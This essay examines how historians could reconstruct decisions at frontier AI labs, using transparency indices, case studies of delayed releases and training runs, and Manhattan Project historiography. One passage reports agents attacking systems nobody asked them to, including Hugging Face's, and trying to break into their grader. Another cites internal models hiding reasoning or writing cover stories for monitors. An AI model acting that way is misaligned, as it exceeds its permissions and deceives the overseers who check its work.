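# Reconstructing the history of frontier AI development: sources, decisions and the limits of analogy

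## Frontier AI development and the records it leaves

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and the work of building them. Few organisations can afford that work. People in the field call these organisations labs, whether they are whole companies, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, or divisions of larger ones, such as Google DeepMind. Universities now build very little at this scale. Industry produced over 90% of the notable models of 2025, according to Stanford HAI (2026), which publishes the annual AI Index.

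A lab's product is a model, which is stored as a file of numbers called weights. During training, a computer adjusts the weights repeatedly until the model predicts its training data well. Anyone with the weights and suitable software and hardware can run the model, but they cannot learn from it why the lab chose that data or who argued against the release date. That information is in planning documents and chat threads, nearly all of them inside the companies.

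### From 2015 to 2026

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit research organisation. In 2017 a group at Google published the transformer, a neural network design that lets a model weigh every word in a passage against the others at once. OpenAI built its GPT series on the transformer. GPT-3, released in 2020, could attempt a new task after seeing a few examples in its prompt. Several people who worked on it left to found Anthropic in 2021. ChatGPT, a chat interface to a later model in the series, came out in November 2022 and made language models a consumer product. GPT-4 followed in March 2023.

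OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, was the first widely used reasoning model, a model that writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, in January 2025, and it briefly matched the best American model that February, as Lynch reported in *Inside the AI Index* (2026). Labs then used such models as AI agents, which carry out a task over many steps using tools such as a code editor or browser. On Terminal-Bench, a test of work at a computer's command line, the success rate rose from 20% in 2025 to 77.3% by April 2026, according to Lynch. In September 2026, Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated that the leading closed models could handle tasks of eight to twelve hours. Agents also leave a new kind of record, the agent log, which preserves their instructions, output and actions in order.

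### Making a model

A lab starts by gathering text, code and images from web crawls, licensed archives and its own users, and adds material that it commissions from people or generates with other models. Engineers then filter the collection. This stage leaves contracts with publishers, filtering code and lists of what went in. The lists can help historians trace mistakes in the data. While checking GPT-4's test results, OpenAI's staff discovered that parts of BIG-bench, a public collection of test tasks, had accidentally been included in the training data, and they dropped BIG-bench from the reported results. Outsiders know this from a footnote, but the data records should show when and how it happened.

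Before committing months of computer time, researchers run small experiments and extrapolate. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives the method. The team trained small models with 1,000 to 10,000 times less training compute than GPT-4 (training compute is the total arithmetic in a run, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP) and fitted a curve to the results:

L(C) = aC^b + c

Here L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next piece of text, and C is the compute. The constants a, b and c come from the fit, and c is the error that no amount of compute removes. Shortly after the main run began, the team used the curve to predict GPT-4's final loss, and the prediction was close. Staff also registered predictions of GPT-4's score on a set of programming problems before training ended. OpenAI's files should therefore contain dated forecasts, along with experiment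 logs (the settings and results of each small run) and the planning documents that requested the computers.

The share of the total effort that goes into this preliminary work seems to vary a good deal. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025), a survey of what AI companies disclose, quotes IBM's estimate that one of its small models cost about $10 million. Data processing took $4 million, while the search for good settings, the final pre-training run and the later training took $2 million each. A history that covered only the final run would therefore miss four fifths of IBM's spending on the model. Writer, which sells models to businesses, reported something closer to the reverse, with about $6 million of its $7–8 million going on compute.

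The main training run is in principle one continuous computation, often lasting weeks or months on thousands of chips. It leaves behind the training code with its version history, a log of the loss, copies of the weights saved at intervals, and messages from engineers who restarted the machines after hardware failures.

The resulting model can continue a text but follows instructions poorly, and later training corrects this. For GPT-4, OpenAI used reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare sample answers and the computer adjusts the model's weights towards the kind of answer they prefer. The instructions to these raters and their ratings survive if somebody keeps them.

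Testing produces scores, raw transcripts and reports from outside experts who tried to provoke harmful behaviour. The lab uses these to write a system card, which it publishes with the model to describe the model's tests, risks and safeguards. The card includes only some of this material and summarises what it includes. For example, OpenAI summarised human judgements on 5,214 prompts in one figure, reporting that judges preferred GPT-4's answers to its predecessor's on 70.2% of them.

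Developers often release models gradually. In Google's description, which Wan and colleagues reproduce, a model goes first to internal testers, then to trusted outsiders, then to a small share of users, with countries and languages added in phases. Somebody has to approve each expansion, presumably in a memo or message.

All of these stages produce chat messages, which may be the records a historian would want most. The code's version history shows to the minute when a change was made, but the argument for making it probably took place in a chat thread.

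### Records, sources and testimony

A record is something people make in the course of their work and keep. A source is anything a historian uses to answer a question. A record becomes a source only when a historian uses it, so a training log that nobody has opened since the run is not yet one. Sources can also come from outside the labs. For example, a satellite photograph of a data centre can be evidence about training compute. Testimony is a person's account of what happened, whether in an interview, a memoir or a courtroom.

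Historians give particular weight to contemporaneous records, which date from the event itself, because the writer did not yet know how things would turn out. For OpenAI's forecasts of GPT-4's performance on programming problems, the dated file in which the team registered its predictions would be such a record. OpenAI wrote the technical report after the run had finished. In it, the company charted the result for one of six groups of problems and covered the other five in a sentence, admitting that GPT-4 had fallen short of the prediction on the easiest group. The report is, however, a contemporaneous record of what OpenAI was willing to make public in March 2023.

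A record also needs provenance, a documented origin and history of custody that helps a historian judge whether it is authentic. A chat message that a company exported from its own system, with sender and date attached, has good provenance, while a cropped screenshot of that message on social media has almost none, even if every word is genuine.

### How publication narrowed

OpenAI described GPT-3 in a long research paper. Its GPT-4 report is also long and includes results from dozens of school and professional exams, but it covers how the model was made in only a few lines. According to the report, GPT-4 is a transformer trained on public and licensed data and then refined using human feedback. OpenAI withheld the architecture, model size, hardware, training compute, dataset construction and training method, citing "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications". The report's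 scaling charts show compute only relative to GPT-4, which is set at 1, so readers cannot get an absolute figure from them.

Staff were no more forthcoming in person. When Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, was asked how the company had reduced the model's tendency to make things up, he answered, "We just teach it not to hallucinate" (Fortune, 2023). A colleague, Jakub Pachocki, added that the model's greater size and larger body of data seemed to be part of the reason. OpenAI cited both competition and safety in one sentence when explaining its decision to withhold information, so an outsider cannot tell from the published text which weighed more.

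*From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) describes the documentation for models after GPT-4 as a fragmented mixture of system cards, launch posts and model pages. A company can edit a web page without notice, so historians need a dated copy of any page they cite.

The Transparency Index extends the picture beyond OpenAI. Its compilers, who come mainly from Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT, score companies on 100 indicators of what they make public about their main model. In the newest edition, from December 2025, Wan and colleagues scored 13 companies and found an average of 40.69, against 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. IBM scored 95, Writer 72 and AI21 Labs 66. The better-known developers did worse: Anthropic 46, Google 41, Amazon 39, OpenAI 35, and xAI 14, level with the image company Midjourney. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) lists DeepSeek at 32 and Alibaba at 26,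 while Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) gives falls from 60 to 31 at Meta and from 55 to 18 at Mistral. (One passage of the paper has Anthropic at 43 and Meta at 28. The higher figures fit the year-on-year changes printed elsewhere in it.)

The fall in the average is a rough guide at best, because the compilers added 55 new indicators, left only nine unchanged and raised the standard for several others. Companies also cooperated less. In 2024, 74% of those the team contacted agreed to submit reports, some with information they had never published before, but in 2025 only 30% did, by Stanford CRFM's count. Cases in which a company stopped disclosing something are clearer evidence of a decline in disclosure. AI21 Labs, one of the top scorers, gave its training compute in 2024 (6.00 × 10^23 FLOP) but not in 2025. Meta published no technical report for its Llama 4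 model, and Google released its documents for Gemini 2.5 so late that British lawmakers complained.

The counts for single items, all from Wan and colleagues, are probably more use to a historian than the totals.

| Stage | Item | Companies disclosing it, of 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Size of the training data | 5 |
| Data | Sources of licensed data | 1 |
| Training run | Compute used in the final run | 2 |
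| Whole project | Cost of building the model | 2 |
| Testing | Results of capability tests | 12 |
| Testing | Results of risk tests, at release | 4 |
| Testing | Overlap between training data and tests | 0 |
| Release | Levels of risk that would change a release decision | 7 |
| Release | Log of changes to the model | 13 |

Developers disclose most about the end of the process, the part customers look at. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each scored at most three points on the 34 indicators that cover data, compute and other inputs. Wan and colleagues point to copyright lawsuits, which discourage openness about data, and to the competitive value of compute. They also argue that these pressures cannot fully explain the low scores, because IBM met all 34 indicators. Their argument is right but limited, because IBM was describing a small model for business customers, and a frontier lab has more to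 lose by disclosing the same information.

The 2026 evidence does not point to a reversal. Stanford HAI found that several of the most resource-intensive systems, including ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, no longer came with training code, parameter counts, dataset sizes or training duration. Companies released 80 of 95 notable models from 2025 without training code, according to Fudan University's summary of the same report. Downloadable weights fill only part of this gap. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found none that included the full recipe for the data.

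### Who holds the records

The labs hold most of this material and decide who sees it. Fragments are held by the cloud companies that rent out computers, the firms that employ raters, outside evaluators, investors, government testing bodies and former employees, many of whom have signed confidentiality agreements.

Private companies have no general duty to open their papers to historians. Freedom of information laws apply to public bodies, so in the United States the federal act covers a lab's document only if an agency holds a copy, and even then trade secrets are exempt. Tax, employment and securities laws require companies to keep certain papers for a time for regulators to use. Newer AI laws add limited disclosure requirements. Wan and colleagues judge that the European Union's AI Act requires developers of frontier models to disclose little to the public, with the main exception of a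 summary of the training data.

Other industries have to document more of their work than frontier AI developers do. In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) give the example of aviation software, where the DO-178C standard requires documentation and traceability throughout a program's life and authorities can audit the result. They argue that in frontier AI, the companies themselves and evaluators under contract largely check the safety claims. They want labs to document their safety decisions, including the trade-offs and the reasons for them. Their concern is legal liability, but these records would also be close to what a historian needs. One weakness is that staff who expect a court to read a memo may write it with that in mind.

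Litigation is the main way outsiders see a company's internal documents against its wishes. In discovery, a stage of a lawsuit, each side must hand over relevant documents and answer questions under oath. A company can withhold some documents under privilege, the legal right to keep communications with its lawyers about legal advice out of evidence.

### What historians have covered

Academic historians have mostly worked on earlier periods. In 2023 the journal *BJHS Themes* published an issue on "Histories of artificial intelligence". *An introduction to the history of AI*, by the issue's editors, acknowledges that historians had only recently begun to pay the subject sustained attention. The articles cover the American state from Truman to George H. W. Bush, the Soviet Union from Stalin to Gorbachev, and Argentina from the nineteenth century onwards. One group deals with researchers in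 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union between the 1950s and the 1980s. A few articles reach the present, covering large image datasets and biometric identification in India, but most of the issue concerns periods well before OpenAI was founded.

This is partly a matter of principle, because the editors think that a history centred on particular systems and their developers hides older histories of management, military power and colonial rule, along with the labour of people who label data and moderate content. Their concern applies to histories based on lab records, since even a complete archive of a lab's chat threads would hold a great deal about its engineers and very little about the people who label its data.

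In *The Missing Interdiscipline*, Grzejdziak-Zdziarski and Loog surveyed more than 40 works on the history of machine learning, a subject another scholar had called virtually nonexistent in 2016. They concluded that it now exists but is neglected. Practitioners wrote many of the general accounts, and they tend to focus on the parts of the history that involve themselves.

In *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, published in Communications of the ACM, the historian Thomas Haigh found that the main professional group for AI grew from 1,241 members in 1973 to about 3,500 by mid-1978. These figures contradict the usual story that AI research collapsed between 1974 and 1980. Haigh argues that any slowdown in military funding hit hardest at a few famous laboratories, whose people later wrote the memoirs. Membership figures are routine records that nobody compiled for posterity. The equivalents for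 today's labs would be staff numbers by team or computing time by project, but in the 2025 index only AI21 Labs, IBM and Writer disclosed even an organisation chart for the teams behind their main model.

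## Which decisions will be hardest to recover

A history of frontier AI has to explain the choices that could have gone another way, such as launching a product early, giving one team most of the computers, or going ahead with a model that some of the staff thought dangerous. A few of these choices will be easy to reconstruct in fifty years, but others may already be impossible to recover. It is worth working out which are which now, while most of the people who took part can still be asked.

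### Five tests

How hard a decision is to recover depends largely on whether anyone wrote it down at the time, whether that record survives, whether people outside the company can see it, whether it shows who made the decision and when, and whether a reader who was not in the room could understand it.

A record can fail any one of these even if it meets the others. Two executives may make a decision on a walk and write nothing down. A team may argue at length in a chat channel that the company's software deletes after a few months. Dates matter because a claim about motive often depends on whether a memo came before or after a rival's launch. A message approving "option B for the big run" is of little use once nobody remembers what the options were.

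In the table, 2 means the answer is usually yes, 1 means yes in part or in some cases, and 0 means usually no. A decision with a low total will be hard to recover. The scores are this report's judgement, because nobody outside the labs has seen enough of their files to measure them, and a well-informed reader could reasonably change many of them by a point. "Access" means access at the end of 2026, without a lawsuit.

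| Kind of decision | Written down | Survives | Access | Date and name | Clear to outsiders | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs stopped or never started | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Division of compute between projects | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Dealings with governments | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Choice of training data | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Choices made by AI agents | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
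| Judgements that a model's risk is acceptable | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| Product launches | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 8 |
| Changes of corporate structure | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 9 |

The totals give the five tests equal weight, but the tests are not equally important. A zero for access can become a two if a court orders a company to hand over its files, or if the company gives its papers to an archive. But if nobody wrote anything down, or somebody destroyed the records, historians have only testimony.

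Changes of corporate structure will be the easiest decisions to reconstruct because the law requires paperwork. Boards pass resolutions and lawyers file dated documents, many of them public, though these records may not give the reasons for a change.

Launches are nearly as well documented. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, reproduced the thread in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, so the date and wording are beyond dispute. The reasons for the launch emerged more slowly. Willison also quotes a February 2023 Forbes article reporting that OpenAI nearly did not release ChatGPT. "None of us were that enamored by it," Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders, told the magazine. In June 2026, three and a half years after the launch, Reuters cited four unnamed sources in reporting that Altman had ordered the quick release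 after hearing rumours of a chatbot at Anthropic, in a story republished by Inside Retail.

Labs publish their judgements about risk in system cards and risk reports, but these rarely name the person who made the final decision or the colleagues who disagreed. Records of training data are detailed, but they score lower on survival because OpenAI deleted its book datasets, as litigation revealed.

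Decisions about how to divide compute are harder to recover. The software that assigns jobs to chips records who used which chips, but probably not the argument between two team leaders over who should have them. Decisions about where to put researchers raise the same difficulty. Reuters reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, moved researchers onto reasoning models around late 2024, after seeing OpenAI's early success with them. The public evidence for this change of direction at a leading lab consists of the accounts of three unnamed people and an approximate date.

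Dealings with governments mix formal documents with conversation. Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 went on sale on a Tuesday in June 2026 and was offline by that Friday. *Emergency Pod* (Schneider 2026) attributed this to a private letter from the US Commerce Department that restricted foreign access. A worry about a jailbreak, a way round the model's safeguards, and a phone call from Andy Jassy, the head of Amazon, apparently prompted the letter. Both the department and the company should have the letter on file, but the call may have left no record except an entry in a phone bill. Governments also leave some agreements among themselves unwritten.

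Logs can record every step an agent takes, to the second, and still explain little about why it took them. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, describes an incident that summer in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of the company Hugging Face, and tried to break into the program grading their work. A historian can probably establish which agent did what, but will find it harder to establish why, since the agents' written reasoning may not be reliable. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported for Axios that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Agents already do a growing share of the labs' research, so their decisions will take up more of any later history.

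### Why inaction leaves so little

A training run that a lab stops halfway leaves a loss curve and some saved weights, while one it never starts may leave only a proposal and a cancelled booking for the chips. Withholding a finished model falls in between, because the weights exist but there is no announcement, price list or first customer. The high score for launches therefore applies only to launches that happened.

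Often there is no single moment of decision. A proposal can lapse because everyone is waiting for someone else to act, and a release can slip month by month until the model is out of date. Before asking about motives, a historian has to show that the option was open, for example because the model worked or the computers were available, and that somebody with the authority to take it said no.

Some kinds of record also reach the public more often than others, which historians call a selection effect. Companies have good reason to talk about restraint that does them credit and little reason to mention a model they shelved because it was mediocre or because money ran short. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that Anthropic has "at many points" given up revenue or a large part of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. He may well be right, but a historian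 would want a dated list of those decisions, along with the failures and budget cuts from the same years.

### The Claude that Anthropic held back

The best-known case concerns Anthropic's first chatbot, Claude. Anthropic gave a short early account in *Core Views on AI Safety*, published in March 2023, the month it launched Claude. Anthropic wrote that it had trained the first version in the spring of 2022 and decided to use the model for safety research rather than release it, and that it was now deploying Claude because "the gap between it and the public state of the art" had shrunk.

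Later accounts give more detail. Perrigo's *Inside Anthropic*, published in TIME, draws on three days at the company in 2024 and interviews with Amodei and nine senior employees. Perrigo writes that Anthropic had about fifty people and had just finished training Claude in the summer of 2022, and that Amodei held it back for further testing because he feared setting off a race to build bigger and perhaps more dangerous systems. Amodei told him that he suspected this had been the right decision but that it was "not totally clear-cut". By February 2026 he sounded surer. On a podcast reported by the Indian broadcaster NDTV, he said that Anthropic had feared an arms race, that waiting had been "very commercially expensive" and had probably lost it the lead in consumer AI, and that the world had probably gained a few months.

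Amodei also called the episode "well documented". Many documents mention it, but the published ones trace back to Anthropic, so in effect they repeat one source's account. Even Reuters, which had its own sources on the rivalry, relied on what Anthropic "later said" when it reported the decision.

The accounts differ slightly on timing. Reuters dates the training to early 2022, Anthropic dates it to the spring, and Perrigo writes that it ended in the summer. Training might have finished in spring and the question of release come up some weeks later, though that is not quite what Perrigo wrote. The accounts also differ on motive. The 2023 passage doesn't mention an arms race, only safety research and the gap between Claude and what the public could already use. A company worried about a race would care about that gap, so the versions are compatible, but concern about a race seems to have entered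 the public account as an explicit motive after ChatGPT had started one.

There is better evidence that the model existed. Anthropic's *Prioritising research on risks posed by AI* says that selected outside researchers had access to Claude from 2022, before it was on sale. If so, their emails, access agreements and saved conversations should be dated and outside the company's control. The OpenAI side of the Reuters story also helps, because the people describing Altman's alarm had no obvious reason to make Anthropic look good. Their accounts can show only that word of a chatbot project had got out by mid-November 2022. This evidence doesn't settle whether Anthropic had a finished product and had chosen not to release it.

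Anthropic gave up a lot by waiting, but this supports its stated motive only if its leaders expected to give up that much. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, studied company decisions about releasing language models in an October 2023 report on costly signals, which are actions whose expense makes a stated intention easier to believe. How much Anthropic had given up became obvious once ChatGPT had succeeded, and Brockman's remark suggests that OpenAI's leaders did not see that success coming. If Anthropic's leaders expected equally little, they did not think they were giving up much. Perrigo writes that Amodei knew a release could bring fame and fortune, but Perrigo was writing two years later. A revenue forecast or a letter to investors from mid-2022 would be far stronger evidence, and investors may well have asked at the time why the company had no product.

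The effect is also in doubt. Perrigo dates ChatGPT's release to about three months after the decision, which fits Amodei's "few months". But Reuters reported that OpenAI had considered launching a chat assistant with GPT-4 in March 2023, and that the rumours about Anthropic shortened the timetable to two weeks. If that is right, Anthropic's unreleased chatbot helped bring ChatGPT forward by about four months, though an earlier release might have started the race even sooner.

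Several records could confirm the core of the story. File dates on the saved weights would show when training ended. Minutes or a chat thread from the summer of 2022 would show who argued for what. The most useful record might be a launch plan with a price and an estimate of the computers needed to serve customers. If Anthropic drew up such a plan and dropped it, its leaders turned down a real option. If it never made one, the fifty-person research company may not have been ready to sell anything, and "held back" would be too strong.

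### The delayed training run of November 2026

Four years later, Anthropic announced an act of restraint while it was still under way. In his essay of 30 November 2026, Amodei wrote that the company had delayed pretraining (the long first stage, in which a model learns from its main body of data) for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said the time was "primarily" for improving the security of the weights and the model's alignment (how reliably it acts as its developers intend). He added that no safety or security incident, or credible suspicion of one, had prompted the delay.

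By the following evening, Semblen's *Anthropic delays training of next AI model*, a page that tracks news coverage, had counted 27 articles and posts from 24 sources. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) is typical in attributing the delay to Amodei. Two dozen outlets repeating one essay do not provide triangulation, which means checking a claim against sources that do not depend on one another.

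Outsiders can narrow down the dates a little. Amodei wrote only that Anthropic had decided "recently". But a company spokesperson had already mentioned a pretraining delay, presumably the same one, to Mills, whose article appeared on 24 November. The decision was therefore at least six days old when the essay came out. If the delay proves to be exactly six weeks, the original start date cannot have been earlier than about 20 November, because an earlier date would have put the new one in December. In that case the company postponed the run close to the planned start or even after it. If the delay is longer, the original date could have been earlier.

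Readers doubted the motive within hours. StanislavKrym (2026) posted the passage on the forum LessWrong, in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. One commenter asked whether anybody could tell the pause from "safety-washing", suggesting that Anthropic had perhaps just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the six weeks on their later training anyway. Another replied that somebody would blow the whistle if the pause were a cover for racing ahead. That is a fair point about a flagrant lie, but a weaker answer to the first commenter's suspicion, because an employee could know the schedule and still not know whether Anthropic had chosen it for safety or convenience.

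The company's own files could largely settle this. A project plan from October with a November start date would show that there was something to delay, and job records would show what the chips were used for in the meantime. Amodei wrote that the next generation required "a higher standard of alignment and security", so there ought to be a document setting out that standard and another, dated around January, certifying that the company has met it. If training resumes without that certification, the sceptics' reading becomes more plausible.

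This time there may also be outside witnesses. In September Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, independent assessors with roughly an employee's access, and called them the key step in making any promise about pace verifiable. They had started work by the time of the second essay. Their notes could be the best source on the delay not written by Anthropic, if they asked about it and somebody keeps the notes.

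The AI Futures Project, which models the course of AI development, has estimated how much the delay achieved. Its median estimate, in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), was that the six weeks would push back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, or about 5–7% of the delay. The group thought its model slightly underestimated the figure. The effect is small because the delay stops one large run while the rest of the company's research continues. Amodei had called six weeks "very substantial", which is compatible with this estimate because he was measuring the delay against the gap between competitors, and American labs are rarely more than a few months apart.

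The group was more impressed by a less noticed promise in the same essay. As an experiment, Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Lifland estimated that keeping to this throughout the period when AI speeds up its own development would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. A history based on headlines would give most of its space to the better-known but smaller measure. Estimates like these depend heavily on the model behind them, and they don't show whether Anthropic was sincere.

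### Models that stay inside

Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates at Anthropic and OpenAI for her Axios article. They told her that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these models are hard to contain or control in internal tests. They also said that many employees no longer believe the models can be released safely. Some staff want to reserve future frontier models for internal use, and others want to stop training new ones.

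There is no serious doubt that such models exist. Mills cites a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that an Anthropic mathematician presented with the help of an unreleased version of Claude, and mathematical results that OpenAI obtained with an unreleased model of its own. The attack on Hugging Face also involved unreleased models.

It is much less clear that anyone has made a decision. One of the article's headlines calls the models "too powerful to ever release", but the text below it describes fears and an unfinished argument. OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back even at a cost, and that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." In Mills's account, neither company named a model that it had decided to withhold.

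Two dozen sources is a lot for a story of this kind, though they may not be independent, since people at one company attend the same meetings and hear the same gossip. Worried employees are also more likely than their colleagues to talk to a reporter. Several of Mills's sources think their executives have lost touch with the danger. Their accounts are useful evidence of opinion inside the labs, but only weak evidence of what the executives intend.

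To write this history, a historian would need each lab's inventory of finished models, with dates and test results, and the minutes of meetings about whether to release them. Usage logs matter just as much, because a model that is never released can still write code and run experiments for the company that owns it. A chronology based on release dates would therefore omit some of the systems that most influenced later development.

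A lab can document such a decision when it wants to. In April 2026 Anthropic published a 244-page system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model whose hacking ability it considered too dangerous for general release. *The Deferral Trap*, a University of Maryland publication on the governance of AI adoption, describes how the company gave access to selected technology partners so that defenders could prepare before others had similar tools. This documentation is far more thorough than the single sentence on the 2022 Claude in the *Core Views* post. But Anthropic chose how to present the case, and partners who were about to use the model needed much of the information anyway.

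### Too few records or too many

Companies that work through chat, shared documents and version control record far more of their daily business than older firms did on paper, and they are adding agents that log everything they do. One could reasonably object, then, that historians in 2070 will have too much to read, and that their main problem will be finding the few messages that mattered, not missing records.

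For some of the decisions in the table, historians will probably have too much material. A major launch will leave plenty of records, and the logs of one agent swarm might take a person years to read. Important evidence can also be hard to find in that volume, such as the only message in which an engineer objects among millions of automatic notices.

The quantity of records depends on activity. A large training run produces logs for every hour it runs, while a run that was never started leaves almost no records, however much the company stores. The same archive can therefore hold too much material on some decisions and too little on others. Things that happened are also easier to search for because they have names. A historian can look up "GPT-4", but a project abandoned after two meetings may never have had a name.

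Having too many records is also an easier problem to solve than having too few. Language models can already read and sort very large collections, and will presumably get better at it, but no tool can recover a conversation that left no trace. A large volume of records also doesn't help with access, on which four of the eight kinds of decision score zero.

Length is a poor guide to completeness even among published documents. In *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, Ball (2026), who grades AI companies on their documentation, points to Amodei's admission in a September essay that although Anthropic's model cards and risk reports run to hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Ball takes this as proof that page count doesn't measure completeness. That distinction is basic for a historian, and a very long report can even make an omission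 harder to spot, because readers assume so many pages must cover everything.

Legislation could fill part of the gap. In his November essay, Amodei proposes requiring companies to complete a risk assessment whenever they begin training a new frontier model or using one internally. That would create a dated record for models that never reach the public, which is what the story Mills reported lacks. It would not cover a training run that a company planned and then dropped, unless the law also required the company to keep its plans.

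## How historians of the atomic bomb and wartime codebreaking worked around secrecy

Historians have already written about expensive technical projects whose owners kept their records secret. The best-known are the American and Soviet atomic bombs. Britain also kept its wartime codebreaking computers secret for about thirty years, and its discovery of a new kind of encryption for more than twenty. In all of these cases the first public account left out something important, and historians revised it as papers and witnesses became available. Some of their methods would work on an AI lab today, but others depended on a government preserving its papers and eventually releasing them.

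### The Smyth Report

In August 1945, within days of using the atomic bomb, the United States published a history of the Manhattan Project, the secret wartime programme that built it. Henry DeWolf Smyth, a Princeton physicist, wrote the history for the project. In *The Smyth Report*, the historian Alex Wellerstein (2017) finds two aims behind it. The science administrators who proposed it wanted citizens to have the basic facts before they debated atomic energy. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, wanted the 500,000 or so people who had worked for him to know that they could talk about whatever was in the report and had to assume that everything else was still secret.

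Groves, Smyth and a security editor drew up rules for the content that spring. A fact could go in if it was already known, if readers could easily deduce it, or if it had "no real bearing on the production of atomic bombs". Most basic physics passed, but much of the chemistry and engineering did not. One chapter covers gaseous diffusion, a way of concentrating the useful kind of uranium by pushing a uranium gas through porous barriers. It gives the principles and some calculations but leaves out how to make the barriers and how engineers stopped the gas from corroding the plant (they coated everything in nickel). The chapter doesn't mark these gaps, so a lay reader could easily take it for a full account.

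Rebecca Press Schwartz's dissertation *The making of the history of the atomic bomb* (2008) argues that these rules, together with Smyth's own taste for physics, skewed later histories toward physics. Readers came to associate the bomb much more with physicists such as Oppenheimer and Fermi than with the chemists, metallurgists and engineers. But at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, the physics divisions had about 20% of the personnel in August 1944, against 22% in chemistry and 28% in engineering and ordnance. Wellerstein, who quotes the figures, warns that many divisions mixed disciplines. He accepts Schwartz's argument but thinks her readers have underrated professional self-interest, since physicists had started the project and held most of its senior posts.

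Another historian, Jimena Canales, proposed a third explanation in 2017, that officials played down chemistry so that the public would not connect the bomb with poison gas. Wellerstein rejected this for two reasons. Smyth's text was final by 31 July, and officials began to worry about such comparisons only after Hiroshima. He had also found no trace of the motive in the report's drafts and correspondence, many of which survive. With so many records available, that absence is reasonable evidence against the theory. Outsiders can usually see far fewer records from an AI lab, so a similar absence there would prove very little.

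Writers also disagree about whether the report was dishonest. Princeton Alumni Weekly's *How the First Historian of the A-Bomb Achieved a Misinformation Coup* calls it a falsified story that people still repeat. The physicist Frank von Hippel, in *Smyth's Report Drew Secrecy Lines and Was Not Misinformation*, replied that Groves had stated in the preface that security limited the contents. Von Hippel is right about the word "misinformation", but an accurate document can still mislead through what it emphasizes, and saying that material is missing doesn't tell readers how much. Historians are still challenging the report's emphasis eighty years later, as the title of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *General Groves invented the atomic bomb, not Oppenheimer* (2026) suggests.

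Outsiders could fill some gaps by reasoning from what the government had published. A group of University of Pennsylvania physicists, who had worked on radar and sonar during the war, held seminars on the science behind the report and turned their notes into a book. According to a letter in Princeton Alumni Weekly from the son or daughter of one of them, they submitted it in 1946, security concerns held it up until 1948, and somebody persuaded them to drop their discussion of implosion, the use of explosives to squeeze the bomb's core. The physicists learned from the request which topic mattered most, but their readers had no way of knowing it had been made.

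### Histories written with clearance

The Atomic Energy Commission, which took over the bomb programme after the war, hired Richard Hewlett as its historian in 1957. He had a security clearance and could read the files. He and Oscar Anderson wrote the first volume of the official history, *The New World* (1962), and the Department of Energy's *History Publications* page still recommends it as the best reference work on the project.

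Hewlett's largest contribution may have been finding and preserving the papers. Wellerstein (2015), in *In Memoriam*, recounts that Hewlett happened on a locked safe in the basement of a commission building. It held the files of Vannevar Bush and James Conant, the two administrators who had proposed the Smyth Report, and these files are now among the main sources for histories of the bomb. Hewlett and Anderson credited the survival of so many records to "classification and multiple copies". Classification kept staff from taking papers home as souvenirs, and offices made so many carbon copies that at least one usually survived.

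Clearance limited what Hewlett could publish. Officials could alter his text, and he could not always cite his sources precisely, because many were still secret. When Wellerstein checked the documents behind Hewlett's book, he often found that Hewlett had paraphrased a document and presented its contents as fact. He also thinks Hewlett assumed too readily that officials acted for good reasons. Barton Hacker, who wrote on radiation safety with a clearance, told Wellerstein that it rarely gave him anything he couldn't have learned without it, and that it caused endless trouble whenever his conclusions embarrassed an existing agency.

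The second official volume, *Atomic Shield*, shows how censoring some facts can make the remaining ones hard to understand. In a comment on Wellerstein's post, Howard Morland, who set out in 1978 to work out the secret of the hydrogen bomb, recalls finding the book unreadable. It described a huge expansion of factories, but the censors had removed the facts about the weapon that explained what the factories were for.

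Richard Rhodes, who had no clearance, wrote *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* (1986) from interviews, memoirs and published science, and it became the standard narrative. Published papers are an excellent source for the discovery of fission and the race to understand it, but they become scarcer in 1940, when physicists in the West began to withhold their results. Someone writing about language models would have the same trouble after GPT-3. Interviews can cover the later period, though they favour people who live long and talk well. Will Thomas, a historian who commented on the same post, read Rhodes in graduate school and the official history later. He found the official history much better for dates, the structure of the project and who was responsible for what. The two books serve different purposes, and a historian of an AI lab would want both kinds.

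### Truman's decision

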